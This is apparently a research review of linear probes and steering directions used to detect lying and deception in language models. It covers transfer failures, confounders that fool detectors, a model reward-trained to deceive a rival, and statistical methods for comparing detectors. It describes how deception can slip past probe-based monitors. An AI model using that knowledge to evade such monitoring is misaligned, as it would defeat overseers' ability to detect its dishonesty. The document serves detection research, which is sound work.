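Nobody can collect examples of every kind of lie in advance, so a lie detector has to work on kinds it was not trained on. Existing detectors often fail at this. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a set of truthful and dishonest replies that includes fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the probes' AUROCs at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

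| Kind of lie | Probe on the response | Probe after a follow-up question | Follow-up probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to have some property, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

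The follow-up question asks whether the last response was deceptive, and the researchers fill in "No" as the answer before reading the activations. The last two columns use the same activations and the same type of probe, so the gap between them comes from the training data. The activations contained information that separated lies from honest answers, but training on DolusChat did not produce a probe that worked on the other lies. More flexible probes did not solve the problem, and training on all three types of DolusChat lie together was never the best choice.

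An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing and means that the probe usually ranked lies about hazardous knowledge as more honest than honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to direct fabrications. A simpler possibility is that the probe had learned to detect something that happened to accompany lying in DolusChat, rather than lying itself.

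*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this second explanation. The researchers asked three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a false statement as a lie if the model's default assistant would contradict it, even if the character believes it. In the easier test, true answers came from the default assistant and false ones from the characters, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing the character's prompt. In the harder test, both true and false answers followed the character's prompt.

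They also built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction that the false answer follows. For example, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high score means that true answers rank above false ones.

| What the detector was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
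|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false DolusChat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
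| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the older detectors do well until both answers follow the same prompt, and all the older ones in the table fail when truth conflicts with obedience. The detector in the second-to-last row uses the method that MacDiarmid and colleagues used to separate triggered sleeper agents from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, but here it is little better than guessing on the easiest test. The obedience test is deliberately extreme. A detector that partly tracks truth will fail it if it gives more weight to obedience, but could still be useful where the two rarely conflict.

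The new probe is a plain logistic regression on simple facts. Its training data include questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, with both the true and the false answer filled in and labeled as true or false, so the perfect score on obedience is expected. The 0.976 on characters absent from the training data is a real gain, which von Klinski and colleagues achieved by changing the training data, without intervening on the model. They also warn that more confounders remain to be found. In Gemma 4 31B, the detector based on "Did you lie?" passed all of their confounder tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

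### Truth and the answer the situation calls for

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) reduces the problem to a game where it can be worked out exactly. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. The model answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the letter.

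| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we train a truth probe on conversations with allies. The secret bit and the required answer are the same on every example, so a probe trained to read the required answer would have exactly the same labels and exactly the same weights. With rivals, the two labels are opposites. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, and therefore

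AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth with rivals, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The model had therefore not erased the true bit, which the 0.006 alone could not show. However, the mixed probe had twice as many examples, including labeled lies, and may simply have read a retained copy of the bit from the prompt.

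The reversal did not happen in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In these models, the probe trained on allies still predicted the true bit with rivals, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Good performance on honest conversations also does not show how well a probe will work with rivals. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on that prompt and one carried over from another prompt were both perfect on allies, but with rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

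As with the bracket models, an intervention could settle whether a probe reads the secret bit or the required answer, but only on inputs where the two differ. If we push the measured quantity toward 1 in a conversation with a rival, the model should answer 0 if the quantity is the secret bit and 1 if it is the required answer. With an ally, it should answer 1 in both cases. Jayabahu studied what the probes measure but not what the model uses, so nobody knows how this test would turn out.

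### Restricting a probe without a causal test

Huang and colleagues, and Campos and colleagues, improved forecasts of correctness by restricting probes to causally chosen parts of the activation. Restricting a probe can also help when the restriction isn't based on a causal test. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2-3B answer the same questions as various characters, including a spin doctor, a flatterer, a whistleblower and a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They trained probes for deception and sycophancy using only an activation's scores on those three directions.

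For most pairs of different datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the whole activation, and the largest gains came where the ordinary probes had transferred worst. Some results got worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as one would expect if the discarded features help only on familiar examples. The evidence covers only ten datasets and two small models, with test sets of 22 to 201 examples. Mahadik and Skapars did not steer with the three directions or ablate them, and better transfer from using fewer dimensions does not by itself show that those dimensions are causal.

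### Whether steering identifies the detectors that transfer

No published study seems to have tested a set of lie detectors by steering or ablation and then checked whether the ones that passed were the ones that transferred. Moustafa and colleagues repeatedly removed directions, but only from recorded activations, to see what a new probe could still detect. Zou and colleagues, who devised one of the detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested, report that they have steered models toward honesty with directions of this kind. That detector scored 0.824 when both answers followed the same character prompt and 0.069 when truth conflicted with obedience, so past success at steering does not guarantee transfer. But this is only one detector, and von Klinski and colleagues did not steer with the version they tested.

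The closest study is *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), which both steered and detected deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One set of prompts instructed the model to deceive or to be honest. The other gave it only an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it did. Luikham trained probes and built steering directions on each set of prompts, then applied them to the other. The deception scores below run from 0 to 100.

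| Measure | Built on instructed, applied to spontaneous | Built on spontaneous, applied to instructed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.918 | 0.999 |
| Fabrication when steering toward deception | 6.2 → 84.8 | 0.0 → 22.4 |
| Omission when steering toward deception | 49.7 → 75.5 | 1.1 → 80.9 |
| Fabrication when steering toward honesty | 6.2 → 1.3 | 92.8 → 37.8 |
| Omission when steering toward honesty | 49.7 → 17.4 | 80.2 → 40.2 |

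Luikham concludes that detection transfers better from spontaneous to instructed deception, and steering transfers better the other way. The table supports the steering claim for fabrication, and for suppressing omissions if one compares the proportion of omissions that remains. But for inducing omissions, the direction from spontaneous deception had the larger effect. The difference in detection may arise partly because instructed deception is easy to detect, since a probe trained on it reaches 1.000 when tested on instructed deception.

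The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe for spontaneous deception trained and tested at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604, compared with 0.981 for one that read the response. Only the first probe forecasts deception, because the second is applied after the model has written the deceptive text. Activations at a token can therefore supply directions that steer the model strongly while only weakly predicting whether it will deceive.

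One explanation is that the direction's score without steering hardly varies between prompts that lead to deception and those that don't, even though steering along it has a large effect. But the probes and steering vectors are hard to compare, because the probes were logistic regressions reading layer 35, while the steering vectors were differences in means applied to layers 19 to 32. A direct comparison would require knowing how well the steering vectors' own scores forecast deception, which Luikham does not report.

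In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, domain-general truth directions had weaker steering effects than narrower ones, another hint that the directions that transfer best may not be the ones that steer best. Choosing among these directions by steering strength would have tended to favor the narrower ones. Two such results are too few to establish a rule, but neither supports the idea that steering identifies the detector that will transfer.

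### A plain probe that transferred well

Correlational probes sometimes work on unfamiliar data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. The researchers discarded ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily, which made individual words less useful to the probe.

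The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, mental health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probes, reading one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, had an average AUROC above 0.91. They performed as well as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the same task, while using about a millionth of the computation. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from a new setting improved the probes noticeably.

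This is much better transfer than most of the lie detectors achieved, and it required no steering or ablation. However, the target is easier because the stakes of a conversation are a property of the input, and GPT-4o could label them from the text alone. Lying also depends on what the model does with the input. A probe can identify requests for medical advice perfectly and still be unable to forecast whether the answers will be honest or correct.

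The results also depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. If one conversation in a hundred had high stakes, about 30 percent of the probe's alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe to decide which conversations to check with a monitor that uses more compute. They also found that the probe still responded to particular words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

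## How to compare a probe with a causally validated direction

Most published comparisons vary several things at once. Counterfactual simulation, for example, reads a different part of the model than an ordinary probe does, reruns the model many times per forecast, and relies on a known algorithm. Any of these differences could explain its higher AUROC. To find out whether causal validation improved a forecast, a researcher has to vary only the rule for choosing the direction.

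### One pool and two ways of choosing

1. Build a pool of candidate directions from one set of labeled prompts. It might contain a difference in means and a dozen ridge probes at each of several layers, all read at the last token of the prompt.
2. On a second set of prompts, measure how well each candidate separates the classes, and choose the best.
3. On the same second set, measure how much steering or ablating each candidate changes the behavior, within a side-effect budget and against controls. Choose the candidate with the largest effect.
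4. Freeze both choices, including the layer, the sign of the direction and any alarm threshold.
5. Run the model without intervention on new prompts, record what it does, and score every prompt with both directions.
6. Compare the two AUROCs.

A useful third choice is the best classifier among the candidates that passed the intervention test. This is closer to normal practice, because few people would monitor a model with a direction that steers strongly but barely detects the behavior.

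Emneby and colleagues built a pool like this from ridge probes with different penalties, and Sadeghi and Becker built one from 13 values of λ plus the difference in means. Neither group then forecast behavior on unfamiliar inputs, so steps 5 and 6 remain for both pools.

Drawing both directions from the same pool rules out the fitting method as an explanation for any difference in how well they forecast behavior. If one direction came from distributed alignment search and the other from logistic regression, they would differ in much more than whether someone had tested them causally. Using the same labeled prompts for both rules out the possibility that one forecasts better because it had more examples or more varied ones.

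Both rules also need the same candidate layers and token positions, because location alone can improve a forecast, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Emneby and colleagues read all their directions at layer 8 of Llama, which they had picked because interventions worked best there. That treats the directions equally, but a probe trained at another layer might have decoded better.

The more candidates a selection rule searches, the more likely it is to find one that scores well by chance. Aamir and Bin Adil measured this effect by shuffling the labels within each question and searching all 784 attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B for the best classifier. In one shuffle out of 20, the best head reached an AUROC of about 0.82 or more, even though the labels were meaningless. Testing on new prompts removes this inflation from the final scores, but a rule with more candidates still has an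 unfair advantage because it has more chances to find a good one.

Freezing the choices before the test prevents its results from influencing them. Sadeghi and Becker chose their best steering direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its advantage on the other half. They had decided beforehand that it had to beat the difference in means by at least 10 percent. The largest gain for truthfulness was 9.6 percent, so they recorded a failure.

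Scoring both directions on the same cases prevents one from getting an easier test. The labels should also come from a single run of the model. When Aamir and Bin Adil repeated a test at lower numerical precision, 10 to 12 percent of the verdicts on the model's replies changed, which is enough to create or hide a small difference between two measures.

If both rules select the same direction, validation made no difference to the forecast. If they select different directions, the result compares only those two directions. To judge the rules themselves, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure with other behaviors or fresh training samples.

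### Baselines that can beat both

A direction may do better in this comparison and still be useless because a simpler measure forecasts behavior better. The simplest alternative is the model's own confidence, which is easy to compute from its output probabilities.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared confidence with a probe on physics problems. They built 155 families of four prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Before the model answered, they tried to forecast which families would be sensitive.

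| Basis of the forecast | AUROC on 135 families |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict whether the model answers correctly | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Entropy, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over next tokens | 0.727 |
| Classifier that sees only the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Another language model asked to judge | 0.480 |

The sensitivity probe's AUROC is only 0.033 higher than entropy's, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so its 0.11 lead over the word classifier may be a weaker reason to read activations than it seems. With thresholds set to give false alarms on 10 percent of the stable families, entropy missed 64 percent of the sensitive families and the probe missed 71 percent. For raising alarms, it therefore helps to compare the measures at a realistic threshold as well as by AUROC.

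Mishra and colleagues also disabled four attention heads at layer 16. This removed the sensitivity in 20 strongly sensitive families, while random perturbations of the same size hardly affected it. But they do not report how well the activity of those heads forecasts sensitivity, so their study doesn't compare a causal measure with the probe.

A probe can outperform a model's confidence on one distinction but not on another. Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe to detect questions that a model could not answer correctly in any of six attempts. Among wrong answers, the probe did this better than the entropy of the first answer token, a measure of confidence, in two of three models. It did no better than entropy in any model at separating repeated errors from errors that varied between attempts.

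A text-only classifier tests whether the forecast needs activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) builds one by counting the words in each prompt, giving rare words more weight, and fitting a logistic regression to the counts using the same training prompts as the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a similar classifier and always guessing the most common class. A text-only classifier is also practical for forecasters because it works on models whose activations they can't see.

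The remaining comparison is with a probe trained on more varied data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognize high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. The data for each property covered four to six kinds of conversation. Probes trained on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested on the others had a typical AUROC of 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instruction-following. On conversations from existing datasets, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

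Adding kinds of conversation is therefore nearly redundant for high stakes but necessary for instructions. For a typical kind, 7 to 11 artificial examples were enough to get half of the improvement that more data could bring.

This probe has different training data, so its score can show only whether the researcher would have done better to put the same effort into data, not whether causal validation helped.

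### Equal resources

Some causal methods use more computation than a probe for each forecast. If counterfactual simulation uses 16 old prompts, for example, a fair comparison also allows the baseline 16 runs. The baseline could be the number of 16 sampled answers that agree, or a probe's average score over 16 rewordings of the prompt.

Extra runs don't always help much. Mishra and colleagues reached 0.760 by averaging activations over all four versions of a problem, while a separately tuned probe that read only one version reached 0.747. Comparing the outputs from two versions gave 0.668. To measure how much of a causal method's lead comes from repetition, a researcher has to give a baseline the same number of runs.

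Knowing the algorithm is also an advantage, so a fair baseline would use that knowledge too. In the PriceTag task, this baseline would use classifiers trained to read the two price checks wherever they are easiest to decode, with the classifiers' confidence as the forecast. If it does as well as value probing at the causal location, the gain came from knowing the algorithm and the interventions added nothing.

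### How many prompts it takes

In an invented test, a model shows some behavior on 50 of 200 new prompts. The causally validated direction has an AUROC of 0.80 and the probe 0.74. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the standard error of an AUROC of A, with p cases that show the behavior and n that do not:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (p × n)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For the validated direction, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so

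SE² = [0.16 + 49 × 0.0267 + 149 × 0.0711] / 7,500 = 0.0016, and SE = 0.040

The same calculation for the probe gives 0.044. Both measures scored the same prompts, so an unusually easy set would raise both AUROCs. If the correlation between the two estimates is 0.6, the standard error of their difference is

√(0.040² + 0.044² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.040 × 0.044) = 0.038

The 95 percent interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.038, or about −0.01 to 0.13. The validated direction may be much better than the probe or slightly worse. Treating the two estimates as independent would have widened this interval to between −0.06 and 0.18.

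| Prompts | Prompts with the behavior | Standard error of the difference | 95 percent interval | Chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0.038 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 36% |
| 800 | 200 | 0.019 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 89% |

If the AUROCs stay the same, 800 prompts are enough to show which direction is better. This has to be judged by the interval for the difference between the AUROCs, because their separate intervals would still overlap, at 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.70 to 0.78, despite the clear difference.

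In a real study, the correlation comes from the data. The statistical package *pROC* draws a new sample of cases with replacement, computes both AUROCs and their difference, and repeats this 2,000 times by default. The standard deviation of those differences estimates the standard error.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more cases. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated that an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.82 requires between 909 and 3,709 cases in each class, depending mainly on how closely the two tests' scores agree and whether the scores are continuous or ratings. A researcher should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would change which measure she uses. If a difference of 0.02 would not, she has no reason to collect thousands of prompts to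 detect it.

### Counting behaviors instead of prompts

The 800 prompts settle the matter only for new prompts that test the same behavior. Suppose the claim is that validated directions forecast better on behaviors nobody has tested. The researcher now tries eight behaviors with 100 prompts each, choosing a probe and a validated direction for each behavior without using any examples of it. The invented differences in AUROC, validated minus probe, are:

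+0.20, +0.15, +0.12, +0.08, +0.02, −0.01, −0.03, −0.05

The differences average 0.06, again across 800 prompts. But the claim is about behaviors, and the sample contains only eight. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.091, so the standard error of their average is 0.091/√8 = 0.032. With so few behaviors, the multiplier is 2.36 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.14, about as wide as the one from 200 prompts on a single behavior.

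More prompts for the same eight behaviors would hardly help. By the formula above, sampling noise accounts for about a third of the variance between behaviors, so even unlimited prompts would only narrow the interval to about 0.00 to 0.12. With 24 behaviors and the same spread, the interval would be 0.02 to 0.10.

Medical statistics has the same problem when several samples come from one patient or animal. According to *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a paper on diagnostic tests in pigs, an ordinary bootstrap then gives intervals that contain the true AUROC less often than they should. The remedy is to resample the units that the claim treats as new. Aamir and Bin Adil resampled questions rather than conversations, because each question appeared in several conversations. For a claim about unseen behaviors, one would resample whole behaviors.

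A related error is holding out groups that are too similar to the training data. Mishra and colleagues held out whole families of prompts, but 71 percent of those families used much the same template as some family in the training data. When they held out entire areas of physics, the AUROC was still 0.750. But they had only three areas, and the result was not significantly better than with shuffled labels (p = 0.37), so it is not evidence of transfer to a new area.

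### From the result to a decision

Here, a measure holds up if it beats the best baseline on unseen cases by a margin fixed in advance. Two measures can both hold up and still disagree about particular prompts. A researcher can find these prompts by setting each threshold so that both measures flag the same share of familiar inputs, then listing the new inputs that only one measure flags.

The probe and the validated direction may disagree because the probe's score depends partly on a feature that has little effect on the model, like the ones Tiwari and colleagues found in their truth probe. If that feature stops correlating with the validated direction, the two measures will disagree more often. An increase in disagreements can therefore be a sign that the inputs have changed, even before anyone has labeled them.

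| Result on unseen cases | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both hold up | Use the better one if the interval for the difference excludes zero. Otherwise use either, and skip the intervention test for similar forecasts. |
| Only the validated direction holds up | Use it on inputs like those in the test, and look for the feature that misled the probe. |
| Only the probe holds up | Use the probe, even though the other direction has the larger causal effect. |
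| Neither holds up | Use the best baseline, and collect more varied training data before trying again. |
| They disagree on particular cases | Label a sample of those cases. If each measure is right about a recognizable type, use it for that type; otherwise send such cases for a closer check. |
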